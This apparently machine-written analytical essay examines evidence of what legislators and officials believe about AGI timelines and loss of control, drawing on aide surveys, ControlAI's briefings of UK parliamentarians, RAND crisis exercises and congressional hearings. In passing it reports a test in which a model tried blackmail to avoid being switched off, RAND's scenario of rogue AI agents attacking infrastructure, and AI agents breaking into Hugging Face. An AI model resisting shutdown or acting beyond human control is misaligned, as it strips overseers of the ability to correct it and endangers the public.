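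This is one of the few poll results about what members of Congress think of AI risk, and it is second-hand because aides answered for the members. An aide may know the member's views or may be guessing from a press release the aide wrote. The question didn't specify which risks, and calling an issue important doesn't commit anyone to act on it. In the same survey, only 13 percent of the aides thought Congress was likely to pass AI regulation that year.

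Among congressional staff, those odds fell from 13 percent in September to 8 percent in November. If about as many aides answered as in June, when there were 146, that is a drop of about seven people. Punchbowl's year-end review shows a larger fall, from 21 percent in July to 13 percent in October and 8 percent in November, but its description of its method lists the July and October surveys as covering lobbyists and others on K Street, and only the November survey as covering congressional staff.

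The mix of House and Senate aides also changes between surveys. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill June 2023 Edition* (2023) lists 146 aides, 73 from each party, with 74 from the House and 72 from the Senate. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill February 2024 Edition* (2024) lists 118 aides, with 85 from the House and 33 from the Senate. That shift alone could change the results. The published counts are of aides rather than offices, so several respondents could be describing the same member.

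More recent editions have asked about the prospects of legislation. In Punchbowl News' *The Canvass 2025* (2025), 25 percent of senior aides thought Congress was likely to override state AI rules in 2026. Punchbowl News (2026) reports that in April 2026, 11 percent thought a federal AI framework was likely to pass in the current Congress. These forecasts do not measure beliefs about AGI, since an aide could expect the bill to fail whether they think AGI is two years away or impossible.

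Readers can easily mistake who answered a poll. Punchbowl News' *Lawmakers want Congress to lead on AI regulation* reports a survey of lawmakers' staff, but its headline attributes the staff's view to the lawmakers.

A separate survey, CNCT's Capitol Pulse, asks congressional aides for their own views, which they can report directly. Institute for Family Studies' *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (2026) reports that 57 percent support a mix of federal and state AI regulation, and that the 12,000 or so aides in Congress have an average age of 27. In HillFaith's *HILL STAFF VIEWS*, a series on the survey's results, 37 percent favoured federal regulation alone. Another instalment reports that 86 percent of aides think government should come first in regulating AI. HillFaith calculated that figure by averaging the Republican (77 percent) and Democratic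 (96 percent) results, which gives the parties equal weight regardless of how many aides from each responded. The published questions are again about regulation.

The largest survey of Washington staff, by Penta Group, is about their use of AI. It covered 2,060 senior staffers in Congress, the administration and federal agencies. Axios' *AI+ Government* reports that 27 percent said AI informs their perspective on a topic, up from 17 percent in 2025. Some officials' opinions about AI may now come partly from AI systems, which makes it even harder to know what they would have thought without them.

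For NOTUS's *I Tried to Document How Every Member of Congress Feels About AI*, the journalist Anusha Mathur collected public statements and bills, sorted 256 members into critical, mixed and positive, and emailed every member to check. Ten agreed to an interview and 38 sent statements, so fewer than one in ten of the 535 members gave a substantive reply. She classed nearly 70 percent of the Republicans as generally positive about AI and nearly 60 percent of the Democrats as generally critical.

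Mathur's emails prompted anxious calls and messages from the communications staff of Democrats she had labelled critical, and about a dozen moved to "mixed". Representative Dave Min of California had told a roundtable that without action on AI he feared "a revolution on our hands". After her email, he sent a statement that called AI innovation "exciting in so many ways" and mentioned challenges for safety and jobs. Both remarks may be sincere, but a survey that collected only the statement would have missed his earlier warning. Mathur sorted members by their attitude to AI in general, so a member who expects AGI soon and welcomes it would be in the same category as one who has never thought about AGI.

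### Questions that suit the sponsor

A poll's sponsor decides whose beliefs it measures. In January 2026, the IBM Institute for Business Value, the research arm of a company that sells AI to governments, worked with Oxford Economics to survey 600 people in defence organisations across 34 countries. The foreword of the resulting report, *Defense and Intelligence in the AI era* (2026), describes interviews with "senior leaders" from NATO and the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. The method page specifies that the respondents were chief information officers and chief technology officers, screened for direct responsibility for AI strategy or implementation. They buy and run AI systems, and few of them are likely to decide a country's policy on AGI.

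The survey questions covered spending, data, the readiness of existing systems, procurement and national control over AI. Sixty-three percent of respondents rated AI very or extremely important to their strategy. The published question on risk was how effective AI can be in helping an organisation "mitigate the following risks". Its ten items include cyber defence, logistics, recruitment and the governance of AI-enabled systems, so it treats poor AI governance as a problem that AI might help to solve. No published question covered AGI dates, loss of control or extinction, though a British officer quoted in the brief wants people to remain "in control at all times".

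Respondents were also asked how many times faster procurement must become to keep pace with AI. The published answers range from "current pace is sufficient", which seven percent chose, to five times faster. They include no option for respondents who thought their organisation was already buying AI too quickly.

Nearly 60 percent of IBM's 600 respondents thought the greater risk lay in falling behind adversaries, while the others were more concerned about moving too fast without safeguards. The Institute for Security and Technology also let respondents choose a balance between the two, and only 29 percent leaned towards speed. The two groups differ in nationality and profession, so wording can't explain the whole gap. But IBM's question forced people who wanted balance to pick a side, and readers who don't know this will take its figure as clear support for prioritizing speed.

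## Private briefings, workshops and crisis exercises

Since 2024, campaigners, think tanks and AI companies have invited officials to private meetings about advanced AI. Accounts of these meetings record information that polls do not collect, such as the questions officials ask, the objections they raise and what they choose to do when told in an exercise that a dangerous AI already exists. However, nearly all the accounts come from the hosts, most of whom wanted something from the officials.

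### What British parliamentarians told ControlAI

The most detailed record is *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, by Leticia García Martínez, a policy adviser at ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns for a ban on developing superintelligence. She reports giving 140 introductory briefings between September 2024 and February 2026, 126 to parliamentarians and 14 to staff alone. MPs made up 42 percent of the sample, members of the House of Lords 35 percent, and members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures 22 percent.

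Most of the lawmakers knew little about AI beforehand. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, her account of the meetings up to May 2025, García Martínez estimates that 80 to 85 percent of parliamentarians were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from occasionally using a chatbot for tasks such as drafting a speech. This is her impression, not a test result, but it fits the 2023 YouGov poll, in which only a minority of MPs felt they understood AI's effects. MPs typically have three to five staffers, many of whom work mainly on constituency problems, so few offices have anyone with time to study the subject. Members were very surprised to hear that when an AI system deceives its users or resists being shut down, no engineer programmed it to do so.

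Policymakers' objections show more than how much they know about AI. One staffer thought ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes", a view García Martínez calls relatively common, and someone who holds it is unlikely to expect AGI soon. A parliamentarian who accepted that a company might build something dangerous was confident that its board would step in. Others doubted that governments could manage so powerful a technology when they had failed to remove videos of suicides from the internet. Some suspected that chief executives warn of extinction to attract investment. Any of these people might refuse to support the campaign, so a count of refusals would not distinguish those who doubt the technology from those who trust companies or doubt that governments can regulate it.

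García Martínez met parliamentarians to persuade them, and did not set out to collect their estimates of dates or probabilities. She warns that they are polite and won't tell a visitor that a meeting was a waste of time, so she judges their interest by what they do afterwards, such as introducing a colleague, sponsoring an event or signing ControlAI's statement.

She had expected large differences between the parties but found few. Party affected a meeting less than a background in computer science, earlier work on problems that need international coordination, or a child with a job in technology.

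### What a signature commits a member to

ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* has the support of more than 100 UK parliamentarians, including Viscount Camrose, a former minister for AI, and Lord Browne of Ladyton, a former defence secretary. Members can agree with each of its three short paragraphs for very different reasons.

In the first, signers note that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and the heads of AI companies have called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. They did so in a one-sentence statement in May 2023. A member could agree that they said this and still think they were all mistaken.

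The second contrasts specialised AI, which the signers welcome, with superintelligent systems, which "would compromise national and global security". The members state this as their own view and without hedging, but it is conditional on superintelligence being built. Someone who expects superintelligence in 2100, or never, could still agree. The danger could also be something other than extinction or loss of control, since a hostile state with a superintelligence that obeyed its orders would compromise British security too.

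In the third paragraph, signers ask the UK to deliver on its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI systems. A member may want this because of bioweapons or deepfakes, and an opposition member may want to remind ministers that they have not kept their promise.

A signer could therefore assign almost any probability to extinction and expect superintelligence at any date. García Martínez interprets signing more generously, writing that signers "acknowledged the concern that AI poses an extinction risk to humanity". This is accurate only in the sense that they acknowledged that other people have the concern.

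García Martínez deliberately relies on the signatories' authority. She explains that if she tells a parliamentarian that AI poses an extinction risk, they will ask "How so?", and she lacks the standing to answer convincingly. Instead, she hands over the list of people who signed the 2023 statement, and members scan the names and sometimes remark that even Bill Gates is on it. This makes it easier for members with no view of their own to join the campaign, so joining is weak evidence that a member has formed a view.

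The signatures are still some evidence of conviction. When ControlAI first showed the text to staffers and MPs, they said that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". They were wrong, which suggests that people in Parliament overestimated how embarrassing the subject was. The early signatures are better evidence than the later ones, because the first supporters had the most reason to expect ridicule. García Martínez says that the first ten or so supporters were the hardest to win, and that after 40 or 50 the campaign began to spread by itself, as supporters introduced colleagues and members saw people they trusted taking part.

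### How ControlAI counts its successes

In May 2025, García Martínez reported that one in three of the lawmakers she had met went on to support the campaign. An analysis on the Effective Altruism Forum put the figure at 48.5 percent a year later, and the total at 125 signatories on 5 May 2026. Of these, 93 were from Westminster, split almost equally between the two Houses, and 32 were from the devolved legislatures.

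The 48.5 percent covers only politicians who did not already support the campaign when the meeting began, so it excludes anyone who signed by email without a meeting or in person before the meeting started. That is a fair way to measure what a briefing achieves, but many signatories were not persuaded by one. ControlAI had held more than 160 meetings. If there were 160 first meetings, each with one politician, 48.5 percent would be about 78 people, and the other 47 signatories, more than a third, would have signed without being briefed first. The true number depends on how many meetings were follow-ups and how many politicians attended each one.

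The rise from 33 to 48.5 percent also does not show that Parliament was becoming more worried, because members who came through a supporter's introduction were probably already more sympathetic, and the briefers had become better at their job. About 46 MPs had signed by May 2026, or 7 percent of the House of Commons.

The forum analysis compares ControlAI's recruitment with that of eight other British campaigns and concludes that it is among the fastest and most efficient in recent political history. The writers belong to Torchbearer Community, which works with ControlAI and which some ControlAI staff helped found. ControlAI supplied some of the data and commented on a draft. The writers disclose all this and recommend giving ControlAI more money.

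ControlAI's support compares less favourably if only MPs are counted, because its total includes peers and devolved members, while two of the strongest rival campaigns counted only MPs.

| Campaign | MPs who signed | Months | MPs per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | about 46 | 16 | 2.9 |
| Zero Hour (climate and nature bill) | 192 | about 66 | 2.9 |
| People's Pledge (referendum on EU membership) | 87 | about 12 | 7.3 |
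| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask (climate law) | 412 | 42 | 9.8 |

By this measure, ControlAI was no faster than Zero Hour and much slower than the People's Pledge and Friends of the Earth. But it had only about three people briefing UK politicians, and its cause was unfamiliar. When the People's Pledge started, 61 percent of the public already wanted a referendum. Friends of the Earth had more than 120 staff and asked MPs only to sign a parliamentary motion, which commits them to little. Recruiting so many parliamentarians with so few staff is impressive, but it can result from skilful lobbying or a statement that is easy to sign, as well as from real alarm.

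On its page about the United States, ControlAI says it has briefed "over 100 US members of Congress and staff" since mid-2025. According to the forum analysis, 18 of these were members and the rest were staff at more than 90 offices.

### Playing the day after AGI

RAND, a US research organisation, runs exercises in which players respond to a crisis caused by advanced AI. According to RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games*, it has run hundreds of these exercises for policymakers, industry leaders, academics and foreign partners. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs, beginning in spring 2025, of the scenario that deals most directly with loss of control.

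Ten to 16 players act as the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level officials who advise the US president on national security, and a facilitator plays the national security adviser. The exercise takes two hours and requires no preparation. Players must assume that the world in 12 to 18 months will be much like today's. In the first turn, an unknown attacker has hit vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the country, killing 26 people in Los Angeles, and the players must advise the president. In the second turn, set a week later, they learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. The agents are spreading through digital systems worldwide and have begun taking over factories, and their goals are unknown.

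In the first turn, the players' advice depended on whom they blamed. If China had attacked, they considered it an act of war and wanted to get ahead of any Chinese move in the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI had done it, they needed China's help to lock down networks within days. These responses were incompatible, but some measures made sense in either case, such as protecting military communications and isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised.

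In the second turn, players in every run wanted to strike back at the AI but did not know how. Their ideas ranged from cutting off a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area. They wanted to shut down the machines most at risk, but did not know which ones those were or whether the government could do it. To decide what to protect, they relied on the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical infrastructure sectors. Some thought civilians should destroy dangerous machines, while others feared civilians would wreck equipment the country needed. Players also wanted a private channel to Beijing, agreed before any crisis, for dealing with a rogue AI.

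Many players admitted that the United States had neither the capabilities nor the plans for such an attack. This would be good evidence if it came from officials, but most of the players did not work for the government. Of the 50 players across the four runs, seven were current or former principals, ten were current or former government staff, and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. One run had 11 officials and no analysts, and another had one official and 11 analysts. Smith and colleagues report what "participants" said without separating the groups, so a view that came up in every run may have come mainly from analysts.

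The note-takers recorded both the needs that players stated and those that the discussion implied, and RAND's researchers then decided which issues had mattered most. Several of RAND's donors, including the investor Jaan Tallinn, fund a lot of work on the dangers of AI, though RAND says donors have no influence over its findings.

Another scenario comes closer to showing what players believe, because it made them choose between two fears. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, summarise six runs in which players first learned that China planned to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading US company announced that it had reached what it called AGI and asked the government for help. Players who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American development or slow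 down China's. Those who stressed safety were willing to give up some of the American lead in exchange for an understanding with Beijing. The split resembles the one between speed and safety in the IST survey, but Predd and colleagues' summary does not include the number of players on each side.

The players also disagreed about what AGI was, and this affected how urgently they acted. Those who thought the first country to build it would gain a lasting advantage were prepared to bypass normal government procedures. Players had trouble judging whether the company's claim was true, and a real president would face the same difficulty.

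Other exercises involve no superhuman AI. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen et al., 2026) describes ten sessions with 119 officials, analysts and other experts. In the scenario, the accidental release of a virus designed with AI caused a pandemic. The players argued over whether AI only helps people who could already make biological weapons or also enables others to make them. Their top priority was better surveillance for new diseases, which would be useful in either case.

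Exercises in Europe have involved more serving officials. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on one session each in Germany, the Netherlands and France, with 15 to 20 senior officials at each. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model with government backing, for cyberattacks. In the second turn, a competitor released an equally capable model that anyone could download, with few safeguards. The officials spent time debating whether they faced a national crisis because they had no agreed threshold for one. They were reluctant to act against a company that their own state had funded, and had to rely on that company's account of how dangerous its model was. These are useful findings about how unprepared officials in three governments felt, but the scenario did not involve AGI or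 loss of control.

### Why a player's choice is not a forecast

A survey can ask people how likely an event is, whereas an exercise shows what they would do if it happened. A player who puts the chance of a rogue AI before 2030 at one in a thousand and another who puts it at one in two can both spend the second turn arguing for a hotline to Beijing, and a note-taker would record the same thing for each. Richard Girven of RAND describes the goal of the series as "not prediction but preparedness".

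Hosts of crisis exercises could also ask players for a forecast. RAND developed the "Day After" method to study nuclear proliferation, and in 1995 it ran a version about attacks on information systems during a war between Iran and the United States. According to RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare*, researchers ran it six times, partly to assess how plausible senior participants found such scenarios. In the AGI exercises, Smith and colleagues set out to learn which issues the players were trying to resolve, what capabilities they wanted and what plans they lacked. None of these questions is about likelihood. Having each player write down a probability before the first turn and again after the second would take five minutes and turn hundreds of exercises into one of the best records of officials' expectations.

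Even those answers would not represent government as a whole. RAND first looked for people whose current or last office dealt significantly with AI policy, then added officials from agencies that AGI might affect, people recommended by other invitees, and policymakers who had shown an interest in AI. Like the IST survey, the exercises therefore probably attracted few people who think rogue AI is science fiction. Players who found the scenario far-fetched in the early runs in spring 2025 may also find it less so since AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

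### Workshops in Ottawa and Washington

On 26 March 2025, the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet, held a one-day workshop in Ottawa with the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank. About 30 people came, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry representatives. They met under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it.

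*AI National Security Scenarios*, the published summary by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, describes five possible versions of 2030. In the first, AI hardly improves. In the second, it advances quickly but stays short of AGI. In two more, people can control superintelligence, which is held by either several rivals or a single actor. In the last, nobody can control it. The organisers chose these scenarios to illustrate neglected risks. Their inclusion does not mean that anyone thought them likely, since Cass-Beggs and da Mota say that a scenarios approach deliberately includes futures that seem unlikely or extreme.

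According to the workshop summary by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, who both worked at CIGI, the "overarching finding" was that governments must prepare for a full range of futures, including the possibility of AGI or superintelligence within five years. An official could agree with that while putting the chance at 3 percent. It is also unclear how many officials did agree, as Cass-Beggs and da Mota note that the summary does not necessarily reflect the views of all participants or their organisations. They also revised the scenarios after the workshop, since the published versions start from the AI of 2026.

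Others cited the workshop without these qualifications. The Network for Strategic Analysis's *What security benefits or risks should the Government of Canada consider* describes an exercise that "walked officials through such risks" and concluded that governments must prepare now for human-level or superhuman systems within five years. A reader could easily take this to mean that Canadian officials expect AGI by 2030.

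An internal document is better evidence of what the Privy Council Office itself thought. Its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Inventory* (2023) was for official use only until Canada's inquiry into foreign interference made it public. The office's analysts thought there might well be "unexpected and unintended leaps in capability" that would take governments by surprise. They wrote this for colleagues, with no campaign to promote, in May 2023, before the Bletchley summit gave officials agreed language on catastrophic risk. The passage concerns the pace of AI and gives no date for AGI.

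The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, held a similar meeting at the US Capitol on 18 September 2025, with the Future of Life Institute as partner and funder. About 80 people from government, universities, industry and civil society attended, including the Democratic representatives Bill Foster and Ted Lieu, who have both spoken publicly about AI. Lieu was not a typical member of Congress. According to the forum analysis of ControlAI, he was the only sitting legislator in the world to have signed a statement on AI extinction risk before ControlAI began its campaign.

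The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) records broad agreement that increasingly capable AI could threaten national security and that uncertainty about timing is a reason to plan early. Estimates of when AGI would arrive "varied widely". The published account mentions predictions of AGI within this decade and in ten to twenty years, as well as the view that the idea is too incoherent or distant to deserve policymakers' attention. For the two predictions, it cites public remarks by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and the AI critic Gary Marcus. Since this meeting too followed the Chatham House Rule, readers can't tell from these citations what dates the participants had in mind, let alone what the two representatives thought.

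The rule against attributing remarks probably makes officials more candid, but it prevents outsiders from checking who said what. At a meeting of 80 people, "several speakers warned" could refer to three academics. An official's silence also goes unrecorded, and hosts can easily report it as broad agreement.

### Interviews and company briefings

Long interviews with serving officials, conducted by researchers with no stake in the answers, would avoid many of these problems. No such study of officials' views on AGI timelines or loss of control seems to have been published. The closest is the handful of interviews in the IST survey, which the Future of Life Institute also funded.

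*AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI paper, draws on conversations with senior national security leaders about how AI will change the balance of power. It groups AI's effects under deterrence and military force, the resources behind national power, and the ability of states to understand a changing world. Loss of control is not one of the three headings. OpenAI sells its products to governments, so the interviewees were talking to a possible supplier, and OpenAI's researchers decided which of their remarks to publish.

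Companies also brief politicians far more often than campaigners do, though they rarely publish what the politicians said. The forum analysis used government disclosures for late 2024 to the end of 2025 and counted at least 530 meetings between British ministers and the AI industry or its supporters, and about one with ControlAI. At the department responsible for AI, industry voices outnumbered all others by nearly nine to one. ControlAI concentrated on backbenchers, so the counts are not directly comparable, but they do show that ministers hear the industry's forecasts most often.

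OpenAI and Anthropic met members of a House committee in Washington in April 2026 to discuss their most advanced cyber models, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026). Representative Andrew Garbarino told Axios that such meetings help make sure that Congress is "asking the right questions", and spoke of supporting American AI against China. At another gathering, lawmakers asked outside experts whether the AI firms were good actors, SecurityWeek reported.

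Politicians also host briefings, and they have their own aims. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders planned a bipartisan briefing for fellow lawmakers on AI's "extraordinary dangers", according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. He was also reportedly preparing a bill to ban the development of superintelligence, so colleagues who attended would have known his position.

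## What members of the United States Congress say in hearings and bills

Members of Congress often discuss AI in public, and official transcripts record much of what they say, but they seldom give dates or probabilities. A reader has to infer their beliefs from who raised the subject, whose words they used and what they proposed to do. Between 2023 and 2026, talk of AI escaping human control spread from a few senators to members of both parties in both chambers. Fewer members have committed to action, and five 2026 bills on catastrophic or uncontrolled AI had a total of 13 named sponsors at launch, out of 535 members of Congress.

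### A question about jobs and a forum on doomsday

On 16 May 2023, a Senate Judiciary subcommittee questioned Sam Altman of OpenAI. The chairman, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, quoted Altman as having called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal then suggested that Altman might have meant the effect on jobs, which he called his own biggest long-term nightmare, and Altman answered about jobs. Someone searching the transcript for talk of extinction would find the quotation and could easily miss that Blumenthal was worried about jobs.

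Republican John Kennedy asked the witnesses to assume that a "berserk wing" of the AI community might use the technology to kill everybody, and to say which rules would prevent it. He also asked them to assume that many members of Congress do not understand AI. He presented both as hypotheses, so his remarks do not show whether he believed either.

That autumn, the Senate's Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, held nine closed AI Insight Forums with Martin Heinrich, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds and Todd Young, both Republicans. The eighth, on 6 December 2023, dealt with risk, alignment and "guarding against doomsday scenarios". The guests' written statements are public, but there is no transcript, so outsiders cannot read what the senators said.

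After nine sessions, the four senators, two Democrats and two Republicans, published their roadmap, *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence*, in May 2024. Its best-known proposal was to spend at least $32 billion a year on AI research outside defence. The doomsday session had less effect on the roadmap. The senators wrote that people did not agree on a definition of AGI, and they asked Senate committees to define it, work out how likely and how large its risks were, and respond accordingly. They thus acknowledged in writing that they had no estimate of those risks, which is fairly good evidence of where Senate leaders stood.

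### What a hearing can show

In a typical hearing, each member gets five minutes, staff write many of the questions, and the chair invites most of the witnesses. For example, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party held a 100-minute hearing on 25 June 2025. Its transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), lists 16 members as present, eight from each party, of whom 14 spoke.

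Three members used their time at the hearing to promote their own bills. Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, the committee's senior Democrat, brought posters and two video clips, asked a witness a question his staff had tested on an AI model, and had to leave early for another hearing. He also asked Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, about an AI model's ability to guess what a diarist had left out. Krishnamoorthi said he knew the answer because Clark had told members about it in an earlier meeting. Some of what members say about AI in hearings therefore comes from private meetings with companies.

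Members who seem to have reached the same worry independently may have heard it from the same person. Mark Beall, one of the three witnesses that day, is a former Pentagon official who runs government affairs at the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group. He also spoke at a House roundtable in April 2026, and his group backed a bill that would require companies to keep an off switch for their AI.

Prepared remarks show which positions a member is willing to take in public. Unplanned replies are rarer and probably closer to what the member thinks. Neither shows what the other 419 representatives believed, since most of them were not on the committee.

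### The hearing of June 2025

The subject was competition with China, and 12 of the 14 speakers brought up China or the AI race. Four used the term AGI or superintelligence: the Democrats Krishnamoorthi, Ritchie Torres and Jill Tokuda, and the Republican Neal Dunn. Krishnamoorthi, Tokuda, Dunn and the Republican Nathaniel Moran raised the possibility that AI might act against people or beyond their control.

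| Member | Remark | What kind of remark |
|---|---|---|
| Krishnamoorthi (D) | No AI, American or Chinese, should be released until it is known to be safe | Own assertion |
| Torres (D) | The first country to reach superintelligence will probably be the century's superpower | Own assertion, about beating China |
| Moran (R) | AI will soon do its own research, sometimes in ways people cannot control | Own assertion, offered as "my understanding" |
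| Moulton (D) | The world needs something like a Geneva convention for extreme uses of AI | Own proposal, aimed mainly at China |
| Tokuda (D) | Superintelligence is one of the largest existential threats | Repeats Beall |
| Tokuda (D) | Could a loss of control produce an AI that acts independently of any state? | Question |
| Dunn (R) | Should I be worried that a model tried blackmail in a test? | Question, about a current system |
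| Johnson (R) | Losing the race could set off a global crisis | Repeats Beall, with a change |

Krishnamoorthi played a clip that he introduced as a scene from the film *The Matrix*, in which humanity fights "a rogue AI army that has broken loose from human control". He called this army a form of AGI. He then said that China was pushing to dominate AGI, "which will inevitably seek to surveil and suppress us". He had moved from the danger of AI that nobody controls to the danger of AI that the Chinese Communist Party controls. The first is a reason to slow down AGI development, but the second may be a reason to hurry, and Krishnamoorthi did not say which worried him more.

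Krishnamoorthi did say that the rule about safety before release should bind American companies as well. He announced that he was working on an AGI Safety Act, which would require AGI to be "aligned with human values" and to obey the laws that apply to people. The blogger thezvi objected in *Congress Asks Better Questions* that nobody knows how to ensure either. If nobody does, a strict reading of the act would ban AGI altogether, though Krishnamoorthi probably did not mean that. *You get to help the AGI Safety Act in Congress*, a post on the forum LessWrong, noted that he had not yet introduced the bill. It still seems to have no bill number or cosponsors.

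Torres made the strongest claim about superintelligence. He compared the race with China to the race with Nazi Germany for the atomic bomb, which only makes sense if he thinks superintelligence is possible and will decide who leads the world. He said nothing about losing control of it. He went on to complain that a pending budget bill would all but repeal tax credits for clean energy, which AI data centres need. He may hold the belief firmly, but it also supported his case for keeping the tax credits.

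Moran came closest to giving a timeline. He said he had learned that AI systems effectively write their own rules and would "soon" be able to carry out their own research and development. Beall told him that an AGI-level system that could build its own successors was "the very clear red line", and Moran replied that he absolutely agreed. But his question was how the United States could use automated research while keeping China from doing the same.

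Dunn asked about an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude tried to blackmail an engineer to avoid being switched off. Clark told him not to worry, because companies carry out such research and publish it. "I am not sure I feel a lot better," Dunn said, "but thank you for your answer." This reply is some of the best evidence in the transcript of what a member felt, because Dunn could hardly have prepared it and it contradicted an expert witness. But it was about an existing system, so it gives little evidence of whether Dunn expected AGI.

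Tokuda asked the most searching question, which was whether a loss of control by any country, "including our own", could give rise to an independent AGI or superintelligence that the whole world would have to deal with. She introduced it by telling Beall that his testimony "makes clear" how large the threat is, which suggests she agreed with him. She asked it only after questions about cuts to federal agencies and who should pay for the power grid, and she had run out of time, so she requested written answers and nobody answered aloud.

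Johnson's remark lost the most context when it was quoted. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI*, a newsletter published that week, quotes Dusty Johnson of South Dakota as saying that the testimony had "scared the hell out of many of these committee members". It includes his next sentence but leaves out the rest. In the transcript, Johnson goes on to say that Beall thinks losing the race could trigger a global crisis, and concludes, "We have got to win." Beall had warned of a crisis if any nation developed superintelligence, particularly a hostile one. Johnson then asked where data centres should be built and whether too much attention to safety would slow the country down. This suggests that he mostly feared the United States losing the race.

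Clark told the committee he expected that "powerful AI", which he likened to a country of geniuses in a data centre, could be built by late 2026 or early 2027. No member disputed the forecast or asked what it was based on. Seth Moulton cited the short timeline in arguing against a then-pending bill that would have suspended state AI laws. Ro Khanna asked when safety tests needed to be ready, was told they should be ready within a year, and moved on to graduate unemployment. Members may have left the date unchallenged because they believed it, because they took it for salesmanship, or because they had only five minutes to ask questions.

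### Was it the most serious discussion Congress had held?

The analyst Peter Wildeford, as quoted by thezvi, called the hearing "the most AGI-serious Congressional discussion in history". Transformer said members showed an awareness that would have been "unthinkable just months ago", but acknowledged that Washington had also seemed to wake up in spring 2023.

Wildeford's claim is too strong. In July 2023, Blumenthal's subcommittee held a hearing on the dangers of AI with Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had all signed the statement on extinction risk two months earlier. The Senate's forum on doomsday scenarios followed in December. In June 2025, by contrast, AGI was a side issue, and thezvi thought most of the talk was "orchestrated rhetoric" about democracy defeating authoritarianism.

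Members of both parties, including two Republicans, brought up loss of control over AI at a hearing that the chairman had called to discuss China. This is stronger evidence of concern than if they had raised it at a hearing on AI risk. But only four of the 14 speakers did so, and that same week Congress was still considering a ten-year halt to state regulation of AI.

### From a roundtable to the "Rogue AI" hearing

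On 16 April 2026, a House Oversight subcommittee held a roundtable on AI and American power. The Associated Press account, available online as the Office of Rep. Dave Min's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), has "fears of 'destruction'" in its headline. The word "destruction" comes from one member, Arizona Republican Eli Crane, who asked whether anyone on the panel believed that "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, told the members he didn't think AI would kill them.

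The other seven members in the account, three Republicans and four Democrats, had different concerns. One asked about pornographic images of real people, and another about civil servants who put sensitive data into chatbots. John McGuire, a Republican from Virginia, feared that an AI might stop American forces, on moral grounds, from taking lethal action. Maxwell Frost, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, predicted that Congress would fail to set rules and that in ten years "the house is on fire", but he did not specify the harm he expected. He also said, probably sincerely, that he had no faith in Congress.

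Three months later, OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, and members started to treat rogue AI as something that had happened. Axios reported in September that Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, had opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the attack. On 30 September, Hawley chaired a Senate subcommittee hearing titled "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks". Liu (2026) reported in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* that Hawley said Altman had declined an invitation to testify.

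Senators were now using "rogue" in a narrower sense than in Krishnamoorthi's film clip. LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that they asked how rogue agents would drive future cyberattacks and how to make developers answer for the damage. Hawley proposed liability, saying "if you break it, you pay for it". That suits a hacked company, which can sue, but nobody would be left to sue after human extinction. Liability can still make companies more careful before anything worse happens, so Hawley's proposal doesn't show that he dismisses the larger danger. Liu reports that the senators disagreed about whether slowing AI would give China the lead.

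The only forecast in these accounts of the hearing came from a witness, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the AI Futures Project. He estimated about a 50 percent chance that companies will automate AI research by the end of 2028. His opening statement is in Kokotajlo (2026), *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*.

### Why a bill is a costlier signal

Asking a question in a hearing involves almost no effort or political risk. To sponsor a bill, members must settle on wording, often recruit a partner and attach their name to a text that opponents can quote for years. Sponsorship can also attract campaign spending for and against them. The New York legislator Alex Bores wrote his state's AI law and then ran for Congress. Leading the Future, a political group funded by AI investors, spent $8 million to help defeat him in a June 2026 primary, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety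 Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Public First, a rival group that favours regulation, spent $15 million supporting him.

Sponsoring a bill is limited evidence of what a member believes, because most bills never reach a vote, and a member who knows this can propose something drastic without facing the consequences. The table lists the sponsors named in launch announcements or early reports. Others may have signed on later.

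| Bill | Launched | Republicans | Democrats | Independents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Data Center Moratorium Act | March 2026 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | June 2026 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| AI Kill Switch Act | July 2026 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
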